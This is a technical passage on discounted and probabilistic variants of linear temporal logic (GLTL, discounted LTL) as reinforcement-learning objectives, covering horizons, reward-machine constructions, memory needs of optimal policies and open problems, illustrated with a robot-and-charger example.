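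If the formula has k operators with expiry probabilities θ₁, …, θₖ, they all expire together with probability θ₁ · θ₂ ⋯ θₖ at each step. The probability that this hasn't happened within H steps is

(1 − θ₁ · θ₂ ⋯ θₖ)^H.

Two runs that agree on the first H labels differ in value by at most this bound, which tends to 0 as H grows. The H needed to bring it below a given tolerance depends only on the formula and the tolerance, not on P.

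The argument as printed includes formulas with the operator "next", but it needs a small repair for them. The formula X a at step H depends on the label at step H + 1, so a simultaneous expiry at step H doesn't settle it. A formula with n nested "next" operators is settled by simultaneous expiries at n + 1 consecutive steps, so the theorem still holds with a larger H.

With θ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives a horizon of 459 steps for one operator, about 46,000 for two and about 4.6 million for three. Nested operators need far fewer steps than this. G_θ F_θ charger is settled once the outer operator has expired and the inner one has expired at that step or later. With probability 0.99, this takes at most about 660 steps.

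The proof also shows that a program can compute the value of a run to any precision. It lists every pattern of coin tosses up to the horizon, checks each against the LTL formula and adds up the probabilities of those that pass. A single operator over 459 steps has about 10¹³⁸ patterns, so the program is no more practical than the PAC algorithm from the general theorem.

Using the compiled automaton is more practical. If the outermost operator is temporal, each step in the combined environment ends the run with probability at least θ, whatever the agent does and whatever P is. The task is then equivalent to one with a discount factor of γ = 1 − θ, so standard PAC algorithms for discounted reward apply. For example, θ = 0.01 gives γ = 0.99. The combined environment is larger than the original only by a factor of the number of automaton states. However, the learner optimises the automaton's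 version of the formula, in which a robot that never visits the charger can score 0.990 for "infinitely often".

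## Discounted LTL: satisfaction that loses value with time

In GLTL, a late success counts for less because the operator may already have expired. Discounted LTL gets a similar effect without randomness in the formula by giving each run a value between 0 and 1, which is higher the earlier a success comes and the later a failure comes. Almagor and colleagues introduced the logic to measure the quality of hardware and software. For example, a system that answers every request at once is better than one that answers after long waits, though both satisfy the same LTL formula.

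Alur and colleagues adapted discounted LTL to reinforcement learning in 2023. If all operators in a formula discount at the same rate, a reward machine with discounted reward reproduces the formula's value exactly for any P. If the rates differ, no such machine exists in general.

### From truth to values

In the adapted version, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. Let val(φ, w) be the value of formula φ on the label sequence w. A proposition has value 1 if it is true in the first entry of w and 0 otherwise. The other rules are

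val(¬φ, w) = 1 − val(φ, w)

val(φ ∨ ψ, w) = the larger of val(φ, w) and val(ψ, w)

val(X_λ φ, w) = λ · val(φ, w[1:])

val(φ U_λ ψ, w) = sup over i ≥ 0 of min{ λⁱ · val(ψ, w[i:]), λʲ · val(φ, w[j:]) for all j < i }.

The value of a conjunction is the smaller of the values of its two parts. F_λ φ stands for true U_λ φ, so its value is the supremum of λⁱ · val(φ, w[i:]), and G_λ φ stands for ¬F_λ ¬φ. If every λ were 1, these rules would give ordinary LTL.

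If the robot first reaches the charger at step n, F_λ charger has value λⁿ. If it first falls at step n, G_λ ¬fallen has value 1 − λⁿ. GLTL gives the same values for θ = 1 − λ, and the two logics differ only on larger formulas.

For "eventually always", suppose the robot arrives at the charger at step n and stays for m steps. This stay is worth λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ) under F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charger, and the run's value is that of its best stay. The factor λ₁ determines how much an early start matters, and λ₂ how much a long stay matters. For "infinitely often", G_λ₁ F_λ₂ charger, the worst wait counts. If the robot still has to wait d steps for the charger at step i, the value is at most 1 − λ₁ⁱ(1 − λ₂ᵈ). With both factors equal to 0.99:

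| Formula | Run | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F G charger | arrives at step 20, stays 200 steps, never returns | 0.708 |
| F G charger | arrives at step 20, stays for good | 0.818 |
| G F charger | arrives at step 10, stays for good | 0.904 |

The original logic, from Almagor and colleagues, is broader. It allows any strictly decreasing discount function that tends to 0, such as 1/(i + 1), and leaves "next" undiscounted. It also keeps LTL's ordinary operators, so a formula can combine an undiscounted "always" with a discounted "eventually", as in G F_λ charger. A robot whose waits for the charger last 1, 2, 3, … steps satisfies G F charger in LTL, but the mixed formula gives it the value 0 because the waits have no upper limit. No ω-regular objective describes the runs to which the mixed formula gives a positive value. But because the original logic contains all of LTL, it also contains formulas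 without a sample bound, so Alur and colleagues discount every temporal operator.

Other discounted logics are older than discounted LTL. As Almagor and colleagues recount, Luca de Alfaro and co-authors added discounting in 2003 to the μ-calculus, a logic built on repeated evaluation, by shrinking the value at each repetition. In 2004 they did the same for CTL, whose formulas describe the branching futures of a state, so that small errors in the model would hardly affect the values. Formulas of this logic can be checked in polynomial time, but it can express less than discounted LTL. Eleni Mandrali's 2012 discounted version of LTL adds up discounted values along the run, whereas discounted LTL uses the best or worst moment.

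### A contradiction worth one half

The charger in the puddle shows how discounting changes the best behaviour. The robot is dry until it steps into the puddle, where it stays. If p means "dry", the objective is

G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p,

always dry and eventually wet. In LTL this is a contradiction, so every policy has satisfaction probability 0 and all are equally good. Under discounted LTL, a robot that stays dry for k steps before getting wet scores

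min{ 1 − λᵏ, λᵏ }.

The first term grows with k and the second shrinks. They are equal when λᵏ = 0.5, or k = log 0.5 / log λ. For λ = 0.99 this is about 68.97, so the best policy waits 69 steps and scores 0.4998. A robot that stays dry forever or starts out wet scores 0.

A deterministic policy needs 69 memory states to make the robot leave after exactly 69 steps, because if a memory state repeated before then, the robot would either leave too soon or wait forever. The number of states needed rises with λ, from 7 for λ = 0.9 to 693 for λ = 0.999. A robot without memory can choose at random when to leave, but for λ = 0.99 its expected score is at most about 0.26.

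The memory that an optimal policy needs for an LTL formula depends on the automaton. Here the memory grows without limit as λ approaches 1, even though the formula stays the same.

### Different discount factors can require infinite memory

With two discount factors, no finite amount of memory may be enough. The example of Alur and colleagues has three states and translates easily to the robot. It first waits for a lift, which arrives with some probability between 0 and 1 at each step. It then charges for as long as it likes, and finally delivers a parcel, which ends the task. The objective is

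F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charging ∧ F_λ₂ delivered, with λ₁ < λ₂.

The robot should have a long charge that starts early, and should also deliver early. If it waits k₀ steps for the lift and charges for k₁ steps, its run is worth

min{ λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁) }.

The first term rises with k₁ and the second falls, so the best k₁ is again close to the point where they meet:

k₁ = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) / log(1/λ₂).

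Since λ₂/λ₁ is above 1, this grows without limit as k₀ does. For λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99:

| Wait for the lift (k₀) | Best charging time (k₁) | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 475 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 948 | 0.00003 |

The robot therefore has to remember how long it waited. A deterministic policy with m memory states either stops charging within m steps or never stops, so after a long enough wait it charges for the wrong length of time. Every waiting time has positive probability, so even one wrong choice lowers the expected value. If both factors equaled λ, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ would be 1 and the best charging time would be about log 0.5 / log λ, however long the robot waited.

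This also rules out a faithful translation. With discounted reward, a reward machine always has an optimal policy that needs no memory beyond the machine's finite state. If the machine were faithful to this formula, that policy would also be optimal for the formula, but no finite-memory policy is optimal for it. The translation would fail even if P were known, including how often the lift comes.

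In practice, a robot that stops counting after 44 steps loses less than 0.01 in value, because a run that has waited that long can be worth at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097.

### A sample bound for every strictly discounted formula

The same cut-off gives a PAC algorithm, even when the formula mixes discount factors. If two runs agree on their first T labels, their values differ by at most λ_max^T, where λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula. With λ_max = 0.99, the first 459 labels determine the value to within 0.01.

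Nesting operators doesn't lengthen this horizon. Suppose that, for any t, the first t labels determine the value of a formula φ to within λᵗ. In F_λ φ, the copy of φ that starts at step i covers only T − i of the first T labels, so its value may be off by up to λ^(T − i). F_λ multiplies that value by λⁱ, reducing the error to at most λ^T, and taking a maximum doesn't increase it. In the general proof for GLTL, however, each additional operator lengthens the horizon.

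Alur and colleagues then use the method that Yang and colleagues use for uniformly continuous objectives. They cut the run off after T steps and include the history of labels in the state. The only reward comes at the end and is the formula's value on the recorded labels. They state that the resulting policy is within 2ε of the best if later labels change the value by at most ε. The general guarantee is 3ε, because the cut-off can raise the learned policy's measured value and lower the best policy's, but choosing a smaller ε makes up for this. The method is no more practical here, since a single proposition and T = 459 give about 10¹³⁸ possible histories.

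### A reward machine for a single discount factor

If all operators share one λ, a finite, label-only reward machine can replace the history. Alur and colleagues proved that every such formula has a machine whose discounted reward, with γ = λ, equals the formula's value on every run. Each policy therefore has the same value for the reward as for the formula, so the translation is faithful and robust for every P, with no threshold to guess.

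They build the machine from the inside of the formula outwards, keeping all rewards between 0 and 1 − λ. The simple cases are:

- For a proposition, the machine reads the first label. It then gives 1 − λ at every step, including the first, if the proposition was true, and 0 at every step otherwise. The total is 1 or 0, because (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1.
- For "not", it replaces each reward c by (1 − λ) − c.
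- For X_λ φ, it gives 0 at the first step and then starts the machine for φ. The delay multiplies the total by λ.

For "or", the new machine runs the two smaller machines side by side and keeps its own total equal to the larger of theirs. It stores ζ, the difference between their totals after n steps, divided by λⁿ. From step n onwards, neither machine can add more than λⁿ to its total. Once ζ reaches 1 or −1, the machine with the lower total can't exceed the other, so the new machine continues as the one with the higher total. "And" works the same way, but with the smaller of the two totals.

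For example, take the contradiction G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p with λ = 2/3. The machine gives these rewards, depending on when p first becomes false:

| p first false at step | Rewards from step 0 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1/3, 1/4, 0, 0, … | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, … | 4/9 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, … | 8/27 |
| never | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

In the second row, the total for the "always" half reaches 1/3 at step 0 and stays there. The total for the "eventually" half reaches 2/9 at step 1 and would pass 1/3 at step 2. The machine follows the smaller total, so at step 2 it gives a reward of only 1/4, which brings its discounted total to 1/3.

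"Eventually" is an endless "or", so F_λ φ has the same value as φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ ∨ … . The machine starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and drops a copy once its total can no longer reach the best one. A copy that starts at step n can earn at most λⁿ, so the machine stops adding copies once the best total reaches λⁿ. "Until" combines both ideas, with a maximum over start times and a minimum within each.

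The proof of correctness uses induction on the number of steps to show that, after each step of a run, the new machine's total is the maximum (or minimum) of the smaller machines' totals. The same therefore holds in the limit.

The machine is finite, though this is less obvious because ζ is a real number. The proof uses a property that every step of the construction preserves: when a machine can return to an internal state, the rewards along the loop are either all 0 or all 1 − λ. While two machines earn the same constant reward, the difference ζ stays at 0 if it is 0 and otherwise grows by a factor of 1/λ per step. If one earns 1 − λ and the other 0, ζ shifts steadily in the first machine's favour. In both cases, a nonzero ζ leaves the range between −1 and 1 after a limited number of steps, so it takes only finitely many values.

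The proof that the machine is finite gives no explicit bound on its size. The machine can be larger than necessary. For F_λ p with λ = 2/3, Alur and colleagues draw one with six states, although two would do. But some growth is unavoidable as λ approaches 1, because the machine's states provide all the memory that an optimal policy needs. For the contradiction above, any suitable machine has at least 69 states if λ = 0.99, and at least 693 if λ = 0.999.

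### Exact optimality with mixed factors

Alur and colleagues list as open the problem of computing an optimal policy when P is available but the discount factors differ. Only exact optimality is at issue, because cutting the run off after T steps, for large enough T, gives a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. An exact algorithm would need a finite description of a policy with infinite memory. Merging state-dependent discount factors into one, as in the two-discount scheme, doesn't help because here two operators discount the same step at different rates.

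Mixed discount factors cause no such difficulty if the question is about the worst run of a system without probabilities. Almagor and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether every run has a value of at least a given threshold. It works because the threshold limits how far an ordinary automaton has to count. With λ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, an event after step 68 comes too late for "eventually" to reach 0.5. For exponential discounting, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

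Almagor and colleagues proved that if discounted LTL formulas may also average two values, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula's value exceeds a threshold on all runs. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) considers a logic with both discounting and averaging, and looks for near-optimal choices instead. The undecidability proof doesn't carry over directly to a policy's value in an MDP, because that value is an average over runs, not one inside the formula.

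Work since 2023 hasn't closed the gap. Boker and Hefetz proved that comparing two discounted-sum automata is undecidable in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023), and studied these automata further in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2025). Their results concern nondeterministic automata and don't settle the problem for MDPs. Two papers on learning from temporal logic leave discounted LTL to future work. *DeepLTL* (2024) trains one policy for many formulas, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) builds rewards from formulas with graded values over finite runs.

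### The worst wait or the chance of surviving every wait

Discounted LTL and GLTL can rank the same two runs in opposite orders. The formula is G F charger, with λ = 0.99 for both operators in discounted LTL and θ = 0.01 for both in GLTL, under the definition with events:

| The robot is at the charger | Discounted LTL | GLTL |
|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 3, 5, … | 0.990 | 0.663 |
| At every step from 30 onwards | 0.740 | 0.740 |

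In discounted LTL, a one-step wait lowers the value by 0.01 at the start and by less later on, and only the wait that lowers it most counts. In GLTL, every wait adds another risk that "eventually" expires before the next visit, and these risks accumulate. The first robot has many short waits and the second has a single long one, so the first scores higher under discounted LTL and the second scores higher under GLTL.

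The first robot satisfies the LTL formula. Its discounted value is λ, so this value tends to 1 as λ → 1, but its GLTL value doesn't tend to 1 if both operators share the same θ.

The two logics also treat "and" differently. For a robot that enters the puddle after 69 steps without seeing whether an operator has expired, GLTL multiplies the probabilities of the two halves to get 0.25, while discounted LTL takes the smaller of the two values, 0.50.

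### What a designer gives up

A run that violates the LTL formula can have a higher discounted value than one that satisfies it. With λ = 0.99 throughout:

| Formula | The robot is at the charger | True in LTL | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F G charger | For the first 200 steps, then never again | no | 0.866 |
| F G charger | From step 20 for good | yes | 0.818 |
| G F charger | For the first 500 steps, then never again | no | 0.993 |
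| G F charger | At steps 9, 19, 29, … | yes | 0.914 |

Raising λ above about 0.991 orders the first two runs correctly, but a robot that stays for 2,000 steps before leaving would again score higher than the one that arrives at step 20. As with θ in GLTL, no fixed λ below 1 makes F_λ goal faithful to F goal in every environment, so the designer has to decide how much delay matters.

A policy's value also no longer shows how likely it is to succeed. If F_λ goal has an expected value of 0.5 with λ = 0.99, the robot may be certain to arrive at step 69, or it may be equally likely to arrive immediately or never. The LTL formula F goal gives the first policy a value of 1 and the second 0.5.
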